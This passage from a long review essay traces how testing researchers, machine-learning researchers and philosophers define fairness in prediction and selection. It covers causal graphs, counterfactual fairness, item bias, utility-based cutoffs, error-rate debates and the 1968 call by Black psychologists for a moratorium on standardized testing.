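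Anastasi said that a common misuse of tests was to confuse measurement with etiology, the study of causes. Linn later quoted the passage to keep causes out of the discussion, because he thought questions about why people perform as they do sometimes clouded debates over whether a test predicts fairly. Colleges can ignore causes if they only want accurate predictions, but they need to consider them to know whether a gap in admissions is an injustice, or what would close it.

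### One set of data, two stories

Hutchinson and Mitchell noticed that a modern result closely resembles Anastasi's argument. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro described two imaginary situations that look different to most people but produce identical data. Suppose a bank lends to two groups of equal size. Let A be 1 for Group 1 and −1 for Group 2, and let Y be 1 for people who would repay and −1 for people who would not.

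In the profiling story, 88% of Group 1 and 12% of Group 2 would repay, for reasons that the bank does not know. Each applicant also has a financial record, which equals Y plus some random noise. Group is a useful clue, so the most accurate score combines the two:

R = record + A

Someone from Group 1 gets two points more than someone from Group 2 with the same record. The bank might get the same result by replacing group membership (A) with a stand-in, such as the languages an applicant speaks at home.

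In the wealth story, the chance of repaying depends on wealth and nothing else:

P(repays) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2 × wealth))

Group 1 is wealthier on average. The most accurate score is now R = wealth, and nobody gains or loses points for belonging to a group.

Hardt and his co-authors chose the distribution of wealth so that the two stories match exactly. Here is how two applicants would appear in each.

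| | Applicant from Group 1 | Applicant from Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Profiling story: record | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Profiling story: points for group | +1 | −1 |
| Wealth story: wealth | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Score, in both stories | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Chance of repaying, in both stories | 95% | 27% |

An auditor who has everyone's group, score and outcome would see the same data in both stories, with a score that satisfies sufficiency and violates separation. To satisfy separation, the bank can subtract A from the score. In the profiling story, this removes the points for group membership and leaves the financial record. In the wealth story, it takes a point from every member of the wealthier group and gives one to every member of the poorer group, which Hardt and colleagues call a form of "corrective discrimination". Some people would defend this policy, but they would need a different argument from the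 one for removing profiling.

Having the records and wealth figures themselves would not help the auditor. In the data, wealth equals the record plus A, and only someone who knows what the columns mean can say which of them influenced the others. Hardt and his co-authors therefore offered their criterion as a way to find problems that need investigation. They warned that neither meeting nor failing it proves whether a score is fair.

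### Later grades do not cause earlier scores

Testing researchers had argued about causes in the 1970s. Darlington based his third equation, the one for the reversed regression line, on a causal idea. Ability affects how well people do on an exam, so if group has no further effect, people of equal ability should average the same score whatever their group. In arrows:

group → ability → exam score

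But his equation uses grades in place of ability. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, Hunter and Schmidt objected in 1976 that grades are only a proxy for ability. Grades that a student earns four years after an entrance exam cannot have caused the exam score. It is more plausible that ability, θ, causes both:

group → θ → exam score

group → θ → grades

The correction makes a large difference. If the effects follow straight lines, the correlation between any two quantities here is the product of the correlations along the path between them. Suppose ability correlates 0.4 with group, 0.9 with exam scores and 0.6 with grades. Then

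corr(A,R) = 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

corr(A,Y) = 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24

corr(R,Y) = 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54

This exam is fair in Darlington's intended sense, because group affects scores only through ability. Yet his third equation allows a corr(A,R) of only 0.24 × 0.54, or 0.13, so by that standard the exam is biased against the lower-scoring group. The equation would classify the exam correctly only if grades measured ability perfectly.

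Hunter and Schmidt concluded that nobody can define the fair use of a test without substantive and causal analysis. An analyst has to know something about the course or job and what makes people succeed in it.

### An admissions graph

The arrows above form a small *causal graph*, in which each arrow means that one thing directly influences another. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed much of the modern theory of such graphs, and one of his examples was graduate admissions at Berkeley. The university admitted a lower share of women than of men. Bickel had shown that this was because women applied to more competitive departments. After adjusting for department, women were admitted at a slightly higher rate than men.

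Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, used the case to introduce their own definitions. The graph has two paths from gender to the decision:

gender → department → decision

gender → decision

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a college with two departments.

| | Men: applied, admitted | Women: applied, admitted | Share admitted: men, women |
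|---|---|---|---|
| Less competitive department | 80, 48 | 20, 13 | 60%, 65% |
| More competitive department | 20, 4 | 80, 20 | 20%, 25% |
| Whole college | 100, 52 | 100, 33 | 52%, 33% |

Women are 19 points behind overall but 5 points ahead in each department. To separate the two paths, imagine that women chose departments in the same proportions as men, while each department went on treating women as it does now. The college would then admit 80 × 65% + 20 × 25%, or 57 women. So

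direct path: 57 − 52 = +5 points

path through department: 33 − 57 = −24 points

and the two add up to the gap of −19. Plečko and Bareinboim's *Causal Fairness Analysis*, a long synthesis of this research, extends the method to any decision. They divide a gap into a direct part, an indirect part that passes through other variables, and a "spurious" part that comes from common causes of group and outcome.

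The arithmetic doesn't show whether the 24 points are unfair. Kilbertus and his co-authors call a variable *resolving* if group influences it in a way that the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory. A decision shows *unresolved discrimination* if any path from group to the decision passes through no resolving variable. If department choice is resolving, only the direct path counts, and it favors women by 5 points. But an analyst may refuse to treat the choice as resolving if they think that schools steered girls away from mathematics, or that the college gives few places to the subjects women prefer. The 24 points then count as well.

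The rule has a causal version of independence as a special case when no variable is resolving, and a causal version of separation when the true outcome is the only resolving variable. These causal versions can give different answers from the statistical ones. A bank that accepts wealth as resolving has no unresolved discrimination in the wealth story but does in the profiling story, even though both stories produce the same data. Kilbertus and colleagues used Hardt's pair of stories to prove that no criterion based only on the data can, in general, detect unresolved discrimination, even for the most accurate possible score.

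One could object that the two stories match only because their inventors tuned the numbers. Data can often rule out some graphs if one assumes that no such coincidences occur, an assumption called *faithfulness*. The paper answers that these coincidences arise naturally with predictive models, because developers tune them to fit data. Even with faithfulness, several graphs usually remain. For example, if two things are correlated and nothing else is known, the data fit an arrow in either direction.

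Kilbertus and his co-authors also describe the opposite starting point, which permits every influence of group except those that pass through a *proxy*, such as a person's name. Suppose teachers take 4 points off essays by students whose names sound foreign. A college that deletes names from its application forms would still be using the lowered marks. To undo the effect, it has to look at the name and add the points back:

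R = school mark + 4 for a foreign-sounding name

Changing only a student's name would then leave R unchanged. Deleting the name is enough only if the name has not affected anything else the college uses. Both approaches require someone to label the variables, which Kilbertus's thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), describes as making "deliberate judgment calls".

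### The same person in another group

Resolving variables and proxies are ways to describe discrimination against groups. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a causal standard for individuals. A score is *counterfactually fair* if a person would have had the same chance of each score as a member of a different group:

P(R = r if the person's group were a) = P(R = r if it were a′)

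Both chances are conditional on everything known about the actual person. To check this, an analyst uses that information to estimate the person's unobserved traits, changes the group in the model, and recalculates everything that depends on the group.

Their example is car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of one race like red cars too, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. To put numbers on it, suppose that

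redness of car = 2 × aggression + 3 for members of that race

A driver of that race whose car scores 7 for redness has an aggression level of 2. If the driver were of a different race but equally aggressive, the car would score 4. An insurer that sets prices by color alone would charge this driver more because of race, even though its formula does not include race. An insurer that first subtracts the 3 points would charge the same in both cases. Kusner and his co-authors showed that an ordinary regression on both color and race makes this correction automatically, so leaving race out can make a fair system unfair.

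The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to use only information that group membership does not influence, directly or indirectly. This is very strict. In the admissions example, a college that treated men and women identically within each department would fail, because gender affects the choice of department. Kusner and his co-authors mention variants that permit chosen causal paths, which again raises the question of which paths to permit.

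Kusner and colleagues also have an unusual answer to the proofs that equal error rates and equal predictive values conflict. Suppose prejudiced employers refuse to hire members of one group, who then default on loans because they have no income. The defaults are real, but group membership helped to cause them. Kusner and colleagues argue that a lender should not use such an outcome as its standard, and should predict from whatever group membership does not affect, such as qualifications. The choice between equal error rates and equal predictive values then no longer matters, because both refer to the rejected outcome. However, the people whom employers turned away would still have no income, so the lender would lose money on some of them, and it may well object to bearing the cost of the employers' prejudice.

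It is also unclear how much counterfactual fairness, an individual standard, adds to demographic parity, a group standard. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that any algorithm satisfying demographic parity can be made counterfactually fair with a trivial change. In tests on several datasets, two simple methods were fairer, more accurate and faster than three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), a reply, disputes that equivalence.

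The first half of Rosenblatt's argument depends on the causal graph. If nothing influences both a person's group and the other variables, the two groups differ only through the effects of group. A score that excludes those effects then has the same distribution in both groups, which is demographic parity. But suppose a lender bases its score on the region where applicants' grandparents lived, and region affects both ethnicity and income. Region is not an effect of the applicant's ethnicity, so the score is counterfactually fair. The average score still differs between ethnic groups, because more members of one group come from poor regions.

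### Is race a cause?

Many statisticians would reject the question "What would this woman's score have been if she were white?" because researchers cannot assign people to a race as they can assign patients to a drug or a placebo. Paul Holland, one of the two researchers who adapted the Mantel-Haenszel procedure for tests, summed up this position in 1986 as "no causation without manipulation."

The question is also vague. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) objects that someone must first choose which alternative worlds to consider. If the woman were white but had grown up in the same neighborhood with the same family income, her predicted score might hardly change. It might change a great deal if she had instead had the typical childhood of a white American.

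In *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, Suk and Lyu (2026) review the main replies. In 2011, Greiner and Rubin proposed studying the perception of race instead, which researchers can manipulate. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers invented résumés that differed only in the names, and those with white-sounding names got about 50% more calls. Critics answer that perception is only a small part of what race is. VanderWeele and Robinson preferred to study factors that can change, such as education, and to ask how much of a racial gap would remain if those factors changed. Sen and Wasow described race as a "bundle of sticks", some of which researchers can manipulate separately.

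Pearl replies that something can be a cause even if nobody can manipulate it. The moon's gravity causes the tides, although nobody can move the moon. He is right about the moon, but physicists agree on the laws that determine what the tides would do without it. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a person's life would have gone if they had been of a different race, so an analyst must supply one, and other analysts may dispute it.

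The replies suit different cases. Studying perception makes sense when a person makes the decision, as when employers read résumés. It would reveal little about how COMPAS calculates a score, because race is not an input and nobody has to perceive it. The perceptions that matter for COMPAS came earlier, for instance when police decided whom to stop, and the graph would have to include them. Kilbertus and colleagues cited the difficulty of intervening on race as a reason to work with proxies such as names.

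### Causal reasoning returns to test questions

Cheng's 2026 comparison of the two fields lists causal fairness as a promising research direction. Suk praised the comparison but objected that Cheng dealt mainly with statistical association and did not develop what causal reasoning adds. She pointed out that, according to the 2014 edition of the testing profession's own *Standards*, it is often unclear whether groups' results differ because of real differences in what the test measures, because of bias, or because of both.

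Suk and her colleague Weicong Lyu had published a causal definition of DIF that February, in *Rethinking Item Fairness Using Single World Intervention Graphs* (2026). They compare two hypothetical worlds, one in which people belong to one group and one in which they belong to another. A question has *causal DIF* if it works differently in the two worlds. When the groups differ in ability, the graph has the same shape as the one for admissions:

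group → ability → answer

group → answer

The path from group to answer through ability is acceptable, because a mathematics question is supposed to measure mathematical ability. Suk, borrowing Kilbertus's term, calls ability a resolving variable here. Only the direct path from group to answer counts as bias. Ordinary differential item functioning (DIF) analysis can also pick up the effects of common causes, such as family income, that affect both group and answers.

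A question from New York's 2019 Regents algebra exam shows the difference. Students had to know that a bicycle has two wheels and a tricycle three, which is obvious to most native speakers but not to everyone still learning English. English learners may also have learned less algebra because they could not follow their teachers. That would lower their ability in algebra, and a fair question should reflect it. But the unfamiliar words make the question harder even for a learner who knows the algebra.

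This definition still treats group as if someone could assign it. In *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, Suk and Lyu sided with Holland and replaced group with parts of it that a researcher could change. For English learners, they separated vocabulary, which affects the answer directly, from understanding lessons in English, which affects it through ability. A researcher could explain the prefixes "bi-" and "tri-" to some students before the exam, or assign some students a teacher who speaks their first language. For a 1980s SAT question about basketball, which about 27% more boys than girls answered correctly, they replaced gender with exposure to male-dominated sports.

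This clarifies the causal question without strengthening the evidence. Suk and Lyu's method assumes that group and the part of it chosen for study always go together in the data, so that every boy has high exposure to sports and every girl has low exposure. Under this and their other assumptions, the formula for the effect of exposure is the same as the usual formula for the effect of gender. We therefore cannot tell from the data whether exposure was responsible or something else was, such as girls' confidence with questions about sports. Suk and Lyu assume there are no such alternatives, and write that it is hard to imagine any for this question.

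Suk and Lyu tried the method on a 12-question mathematics test taken by 2,200 American adults. Two of the questions expressed numbers in words, such as a "quarter" of a mile and a "dozen" books. They counted people as proficient in English if they got at least half marks on a vocabulary test, estimated mathematical ability from the other ten questions, and adjusted for household income and college education. The method flagged both questions, and Suk and Lyu attributed the difference to vocabulary. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure and another traditional method also flagged them. The new method adds an explanation, which is correct only if Suk and Lyu left out nothing that affects both vocabulary and the answers, as patience with long texts might.

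The method for groups that differ in ability also needs a lot of data. In simulations where bias changed the odds of a right answer to a question by a factor of about 1.6, the method detected the bias 13% of the time with 1,000 test-takers and 78% of the time with 4,000. The simpler method, for groups of equal ability, detected it 47% and 97% of the time. These figures assume the analyst knows everyone's true ability.

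An experiment would be more convincing than any of these reanalyses. Suk and Lyu describe a hypothetical one, in which researchers randomly choose some students to get a short lesson on the rules of basketball and give the rest an irrelevant or confusing one. If the lesson helped girls of a given ability to answer the question, unfamiliarity with the sport was at least part of the cause. Test makers could run such an experiment cheaply. A similar experiment is much harder to imagine for the influences behind a COMPAS score, which include years of schooling, work and policing.

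## Who decides what counts as fair

Even if a college could fully explain a gap between groups, it would still have to decide how many applicants to admit from each. In Cole's case B, nobody disputes the numbers, but the rival definitions still lead to different admissions. By the mid-1970s, several of the people who had written or compared the definitions had concluded that there was no statistical way to choose among them. Hutchinson and Mitchell quote Thorndike as writing in 1974 that "one's value system is deeply involved" in judging whether a use of a test is fair. Cole had set out to identify the values behind each definition so that practitioners could choose one and apply it.

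Petersen and Novick thought that some of the rules did not reliably express their supporters' values. Su describes two of their objections to Thorndike's and Cole's rules. The first objection is that the rules use the wrong conditional probability. A selector knows an applicant's score but not the outcome, so the useful figure is the chance of success given the score. Cole's rule starts from the people who would succeed, and nobody can identify them when making the decision. The second is that the rules can work against a minority. If Chinese or Japanese American applicants do better than white applicants, both rules give the white majority the lower cutoff.

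Novick and Petersen wanted researchers to look for "some rational basis for providing compensatory treatment for the disadvantaged" instead of hiding the compensation in a definition of fairness. In 1976 Linn similarly complained that "values are implicit in the models" and wanted people to deal with them explicitly. That year Lee Cronbach, one of the best-known testing researchers of the time, published *Equity in Selection: Where Psychometrics and Political Philosophy Meet*. He argued that a selection rule settles a conflict between groups with competing interests, so whoever proposes one should state the values behind it.

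### Darlington's k

Darlington had suggested a way to do this in 1971. After showing that four definitions conflict, he proposed that people stop asking whether a test was culturally fair and ask whether it was "culturally optimum". The institution first decides how much performance it would give up to select someone from a particular group, and calls that amount k. If A is 0 for minority applicants and 1 for majority applicants, it then selects the people with the highest predicted values of

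Y − kA

Suppose k is a quarter of a grade point. A minority applicant with a predicted average of 2.50 then ranks level with a majority applicant whose predicted average is 2.75. If the line

predicted Y = 0.5 + 0.025R

fits both groups, a quarter of a grade point is worth 0.25 ÷ 0.025, or 10 points on the exam, so the college sets the minority's cutoff 10 points lower. If k is 0, the college simply takes the people with the highest predicted grades.

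This definition separates two questions that the other definitions mix together. Darlington, as quoted by Su, calls the size of k a "subjective, policy-level question". How well a test predicts Y − kA is an empirical question that psychologists can answer without agreeing on politics.

A college that chooses k decides how much it will give up in expected grades to admit a minority applicant, and the number admitted then depends on the applicants. In Cole's examples k was always half a standard deviation of grades, but the minority got 46 of the 100 places in case A and only 3 in case E. A quota sets that number directly, so the k it implies can vary. In case B, a proportional quota of 20 places leads to the same admissions as a k of half a standard deviation. A college that prefers quotas is therefore also accepting some k, which it could calculate.

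### Three ethical positions

In their 1976 article, Hunter and Schmidt approached the problem from moral theory. They described three positions that a reasonable person might hold and argued that these are incompatible.

An *unqualified individualist* wants the institution to choose the people who will perform best, using any information that improves the prediction, including race or sex. This view supports Cleary's definition, with a separate regression line for each group whenever the lines differ. A *qualified individualist* also wants to reward individual merit but refuses to use race or sex, even when they would improve the prediction, so the same equation must apply to everyone. A supporter of *quotas* thinks each group is entitled to a share of the places. Hunter and Schmidt counted Thorndike's rule as a kind of quota, because it bases each group's share on how many of its members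 would succeed.

Cases A and B show how the positions differ. In both cases, the minority averages one standard deviation lower than the majority on the exam, but it matches the majority in college grades only in case A.

| Minority applicants admitted | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified individualism | 20 | 4 |
| Qualified individualism | 4 | 4 |
| Proportional quota | 20 | 20 |

A qualified individualist who has only exam scores cannot tell the two cases apart, and admits 4 minority applicants in each. In case A, ignoring race hurts the minority, because it turns away 16 people whom an unqualified individualist would admit on their predicted grades. In most real data, ignoring race helps Black applicants. A single prediction line for all students overpredicts Black students' grades, so an unqualified individualist would adjust their predictions downward. Someone who supports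 or opposes race-blind selection because of its effect on a minority may therefore have to change sides when the data change.

### Putting a value on each outcome

Su and her supervisor, Alan Gross, published a more general method in 1975, borrowed from decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. For each group, an institution gives a number, called a *utility*, to each of four outcomes: accepting or rejecting someone who would succeed, and accepting or rejecting someone who would fail. It then sets the cutoffs that give the highest total utility on average.

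Suppose that a success is worth 1, a failure costs 1, and rejecting someone counts as 0. Selecting an applicant whose chance of success is p then has an expected utility of

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1

which is positive if p is above 50%. If the college decides that a success by a disadvantaged applicant is worth 1.5, the expected utility is

p × 1.5 − (1 − p) × 1

which is positive if p is above 40%. An applicant with a 45% chance would get in if disadvantaged and not otherwise. In general, the cutoff is the cost of a failure divided by the sum of that cost and the value of a success.

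These cutoffs apply only if the college has room for everyone who clears them. Petersen (1976), in *An Expected Utility Model for “Optimal” Selection*, covered both this situation and selection for a limited number of places. When places are limited, the college should fill them so that the last person admitted from each group adds the same amount. Write P₁ for the chance of success of the last disadvantaged applicant admitted and P₂ for that of the last other applicant. Then

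1.5P₁ − (1 − P₁) = P₂ − (1 − P₂)

so P₁ = 0.8P₂. If the minority in case B is the disadvantaged group, the two chances are about 54% and 67%, and the minority gets 12 places. That is three times as many as when successes have equal value, and one fewer than under Thorndike's rule.

The calculation also works in reverse. Su took the cutoffs that each 1970s rule produces and asked what values would make them optimal. If successes by majority applicants are worth 1 and failures cost 1 in both groups, the implied value of a minority success is

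2P₂ ÷ P₁ − 1

The answer is always 1 or close to it under Cleary's rule and Einhorn and Bass's, but it depends on the applicants under the other two rules.

| Case | Implied value of a minority success: Thorndike | Cole |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| C | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| D | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| E | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| D, with the groups swapped | 0.0 | −0.3 |

In case D, a college that followed Cole's rule would be acting as if a minority student's success were worth nearly five times as much as a majority student's. In the last row, where the minority is the stronger group, it would be acting as if a minority student's success were a small loss. No college would publicly state either policy. The college could also reach the same cutoffs by treating minority failures as less serious, but any set of values that explained the cutoffs would have to change from case to case.

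Cole could answer that her rule concerns what a college owes to capable applicants, not the value of a success. People do not usually measure an obligation by its usefulness. Courts, for example, do not give defendants fairer trials when acquitting them would be more useful. Sawyer, Cole and Cole, who also used decision theory in 1976, described the disagreement as one between "equal treatment for equal prediction" and "equal selection for equal success". A single scale of utilities can show how much of one aim must be given up to achieve more of the other, but it cannot show that either aim is mistaken.

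### Whose values?

Su proposed that a committee of faculty and students should set the utilities at a college, and a committee of managers and personnel staff at a company. She expected this to be hard, because people give inconsistent answers when asked several times how much an outcome is worth. She suggested using psychologists' scaling methods to turn such judgments into usable numbers. Institutions and applicants also rank the outcomes differently. A college may think it worse to admit someone who fails than to reject someone capable, while applicants are likely to feel the opposite.

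Su accepted that no procedure would seem fair to everyone. On her account, whether people call a procedure fair depends on whether they agree with its utilities. This is a serious weakness in a theory of fairness, because an employer who valued white employees' successes at 1.5 and everyone else's at 1 could also calculate an optimal procedure. The method would expose the prejudice, but we would need an outside standard to condemn it.

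Su tried to find the values of a real institution, the City University of New York. In 1970 it had promised a place to every high school graduate, but its senior colleges had more applicants than places. Su studied four of them. She had no record of individuals' race, so she compared graduates of high schools with fewer than 10% white students to graduates of schools with more than 90%. At the estimated cutoffs, applicants from the first group were between 49% and 78% as likely as those from the second to reach a 2.0 average. If the colleges considered failures equally bad in both groups, they were valuing successes from the first group between 1.6 and 3.1 times as much as successes from the second.

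Su then compared men and women from twelve high schools. The implied values favored women at two schools and men at ten. She found it implausible that one admissions office viewed the sexes differently for each high school, and she blamed the inconsistency on the university's failure to state its utilities.

Chance is at least as good an explanation. She predicted grades from six measures, with a separate equation for each sex at each school, and one school had admitted only about 16 men. The estimated correlation between predictions and grades there was 0.95, far higher than any admissions formula achieves. She also did not know which information the office had used. An outsider needs much more data than this to infer an institution's values from its decisions.

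Stating the weights openly makes them politically vulnerable, because opponents can attack a rule that gives one group's successes a weight of 1.5 more easily than a vague commitment to diversity. In 1991 Congress banned employers from adjusting test scores by race or sex. Novick and Ellis had proposed in 1977 that institutions compensate people for their own disadvantages instead of their group's. A miner's son might then get extra weight and a surgeon's daughter none, whatever their race. This answers the complaint that group weights help people who do not need it. But a college would have to measure disadvantage, and if many poor applicants are white, the policy may do little to close the racial gap.

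### Worldviews in machine learning

Computer scientists began to state their assumptions in a similar way in 2016. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, in *On the (Im)possibility of Fairness*, distinguished what a decision-maker wants to know about people, such as their ability, from what the decision-maker can observe, such as their exam scores. They described two worldviews about the gap between them.

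Under the worldview "what you see is what you get", scores reflect ability reasonably well. Under "we're all equal", the groups have the same abilities, and any difference in their scores comes from faulty measurement. Suppose one group averages 70 on an exam and the other 60, with the same spread. A college with the first worldview should use one cutoff for everyone, because it assumes that people with similar scores have similar abilities. A college with the second should lower the cutoff by 10 points for the lower-scoring group, which gives both groups the same admission rate. Friedler and her colleagues showed that a method designed for one worldview can be unfair if the other is correct.

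The worldviews resemble Hunter and Schmidt's three positions less than they appear to. The positions are about what an institution ought to do, and people can disagree about that even when they know all the facts. The worldviews are, at least on their face, claims about how far a measurement can be trusted, and evidence can count against them. Someone who accepts the first worldview can still support quotas. They might believe that an exam measures ability accurately, that one group has less of it because of bad schools, and that the group deserves extra places as compensation. People can adopt "we're all equal" as a moral stance instead of a factual claim, but then one slogan covers two arguments that Hunter and Schmidt kept apart. However, Hunter and Schmidt had no equally simple way to show how a belief about measurement affects which rule makes sense.

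Testing researchers who turned from studying selection to studying biased questions still relied on value judgments. Differential item functioning compares people of equal ability, which is an appealing standard if ability should decide who gets a place. Francis Galton and other founders of mental testing had openly supported eugenics and described the society they wanted to build with testing. Their successors rejected eugenics but usually kept the idea that opportunities should depend on measured ability. Technical papers on test questions seldom defend that idea, because it does not appear in the equations.

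### The cost of equal error rates

Expected-utility selection came back in research on bail. In *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues assigned a benefit of 1 to preventing a violent crime and a harm of c to detaining a defendant. The best policy under these values is to detain everyone whose risk of committing a violent crime is above c, whatever their race. Su had reached the same result for college admissions. If a college places the same values on outcomes for both groups, applicants at the cutoff have the same chance of success in each group.

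They then used the Broward County data to estimate the effects of satisfying other definitions of fairness while detaining the same number of people. Equalizing false positive rates would require different thresholds for Black and white defendants and would raise violent crime by an estimated 7%. Equalizing detention rates would raise it by an estimated 9%. About one in seven people detained under the first policy, and one in six under the second, would be low-risk defendants whom the best policy would release.

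These estimates do for a court what Cole's tables did for imaginary colleges, and they are more persuasive because the defendants were real. But they measure crime by arrests, with all the problems of that label. They also give no weight to racial disparity in detention itself, which in Darlington's terms means setting k to zero. A judge who believed that unequal detention damaged Black neighborhoods could add that harm to the calculation and might then prefer different thresholds.

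Goel and other colleagues later asked people to state such preferences, in *Learning to Be Fair*. Their example is a government program that offers free rides to people with court dates, where one group lives farther from the courthouse. Suppose a ride costs $10 for the nearer group and $20 for the farther one, and the budget is $6,000. Spending it all on the nearer group buys 600 rides. Spending equally on the two groups buys 450, and giving each group the same number of rides buys 400. Fewer rides may mean more people punished for missing court. The paper proposes asking those affected how they would trade total appearances against equality, then computing the policy that best fits their answers, an approach similar to Su's committee but with better software and a wider membership.

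Machine-learning researchers have studied how a decision affects the person selected, which the testing literature mostly did not. In 2018 Liu, Dean and colleagues studied lending in which a default lowers the borrower's credit score. Suppose that a repaid loan raises the score by 75 points and a default lowers it by 150, while the bank gains 1 unit from a repayment and loses 4 from a default. The bank makes money on people with more than an 80% chance of repaying, but borrowers' scores rise on average if the chance is above 67%. A fairness rule that makes the bank lend to people with a 70% chance would therefore help them at the bank's expense. If the rule also made the bank lend to people with a 60% chance, their scores would fall on average, even though the rule was supposed to help them.

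Su saw that applicants and institutions value outcomes differently, but her procedure optimized the decision-maker's utilities. In a 2020 paper, Lily Hu and Yiling Chen went further and showed that a stricter parity requirement can make both groups worse off. Welfare economists usually evaluate such choices by adding up everyone's well-being, often giving extra weight to gains by people who are worse off. These weights depend on how badly off someone is, much as Novick and Ellis wanted, but somebody still has to decide how steeply they should rise.

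### Does a higher error rate wrong anyone?

Philosophers have mostly asked instead whether a group with a higher false positive rate has a complaint at all. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman defended a version of this complaint in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argued that equal predictive values concern what to believe about people with a given score, whereas fairness is about how to act. She looked at the ratio of false positives to false negatives because it can reveal how a decision-maker balances the two kinds of mistake. Criminal courts make a similar choice when they require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which lets some guilty people go in order to protect the innocent.

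In ProPublica's counts, there were 1.5 false positives for every false negative among Black defendants and 0.8 among white defendants. The county appears to have worried more about missing a dangerous defendant than about wrongly flagging a harmless one when the defendant was Black, and the reverse when the defendant was white. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King (2025) hold that fairness requires equal care for each group and treat a difference in this ratio as prima facie evidence of unfairness.

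When base rates differ, the ratio of false positives to false negatives is weak evidence of how much a decision-maker cares about each mistake. In the example, the base rates were 50% in Group 1 and 80% in Group 2, and the error rates were identical. But the college made 20 false positives and 10 false negatives in Group 1, and 8 and 16 in Group 2, so the ratios were 2 and 0.5. Su's calculation is a more direct check because it compares the people at the cutoff, but it needs trustworthy estimates of their chances, which an auditor may not have.

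Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) contains the best-known argument against treating error rates as a condition of fairness. In its example, each person has a coin with a known chance of landing heads and is assigned to one of two rooms. A predictor gives each person a score equal to that chance. Suppose Room 1 has 12 coins with a 75% chance of heads and 8 with a 12.5% chance, while Room 2 has 10 with a 60% chance and 10 with a 40% chance. The predictor predicts heads for any coin with a chance above 50%.

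| Expected results | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The predictor treats every coin correctly and ignores the rooms, so it seems hard to call it unfair to anyone. But its error rates and predictive values differ between the rooms, even though the base rates are equal. Of the criteria Hedden considered, this leaves only calibration as a possible necessary condition of fairness. Borsboom and his colleagues had found the same pattern in tests that measure ability equally well in both groups.

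The example is convincing for coins because a coin's chance of heads belongs to that coin. A defendant's score of 0.7 is an average over people who resemble the defendant in whatever the developer chose to record, and with other records the score might be 0.5. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Hu replied to Hedden in 2025 that a calibrated score does not mean the same thing for everyone. Suppose that 70% of both Black and white defendants with a score of 0.7 reoffend, but 80% of the young and 60% of the old with that score do. The score is then calibrated by race but not by age. Unless a score is perfectly accurate, some way of grouping people will always show such a difference, so calibration also requires someone to decide which groups matter.

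In a 2021 article, Robert Long argued against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. He argued that a higher rate gives nobody a complaint if the decision-maker has held everyone to the same standard. The measure can also improve without anyone being treated better. Police in Broward County could lower the false positive rate for Black defendants to that of white defendants by arresting about 1,640 more Black people who pose no risk, as long as COMPAS rated them all low. The 805 Black defendants wrongly rated higher risk would still have those ratings.

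The debate has returned, apparently independently, to Petersen and Novick's objection about the wrong conditional probability. Critics of error-rate parity say that fairness depends on what the decision-maker could know at the time. Its defenders say that it also depends on who bears the mistakes, which is why Cole started from the applicants who would succeed. The philosophers have examined both sides more carefully than the testing researchers did, but few have calculated, as Su did, what a preferred criterion would require an institution to do in different populations.

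Philosophers disagree about whether fairness means reflecting real differences accurately. Benjamin Eva proposed in 2022 that groups' average scores should follow their base rates, because it seems unfair to rate two groups as equally risky if one is riskier. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives airport security as a counterexample. Airports scan everyone's bag, although some passengers are much less likely than others to be carrying a weapon, and many people think the procedure is fair because it applies to everyone. Similarly, Hunter and Schmidt's qualified individualists would give up some accuracy to avoid treating people differently because of their race or sex.

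Lazar and Stone's 2023 proposal is closer to Cole's. They call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. A hospital whose model misses more illness in Black patients could not use the theorems as an excuse if better records would fix the problem. Cole likewise wanted colleges to bear the consequences of a poor test so that they would look for a better one. The word "unreasonably" leaves open how much accuracy the better-off group should give up, which Darlington would have wanted stated as a number.

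## What happened when the criteria met courts, employers and critics

The researchers and philosophers described so far disagreed about how institutions should use scores, but few doubted that institutions should use them. Many critics of testing, however, wanted schools to stop testing, at least for a time, and did not trust the testing profession to judge its own products.

### The call to stop testing

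The Association of Black Psychologists began in September 1968, when more than 200 Black psychologists met in San Francisco during the convention of the American Psychological Association (APA). Hutchinson and Mitchell say that its "Petition of Concerns" called for a moratorium on standardized tests, but the petition's text in the association's *About ABPsi* does not mention tests. Its three complaints concern the small number of Black psychologists and students, the APA's neglect of poverty and racism, and the lack of Black representation in the APA's structure.

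The demand about tests came in a separate statement, which the association's co-founder Robert Williams reproduced in a 1974 history. *Reading the Journal of Black Psychology* (Crump, 2020) quotes the statement. The association supported parents who refused to let their children take achievement, intelligence, aptitude and performance tests. It said that schools used these tests to label Black children uneducable, place them in special classes and lower tracks, give them an inferior education, deny them higher education and destroy their intellectual growth.

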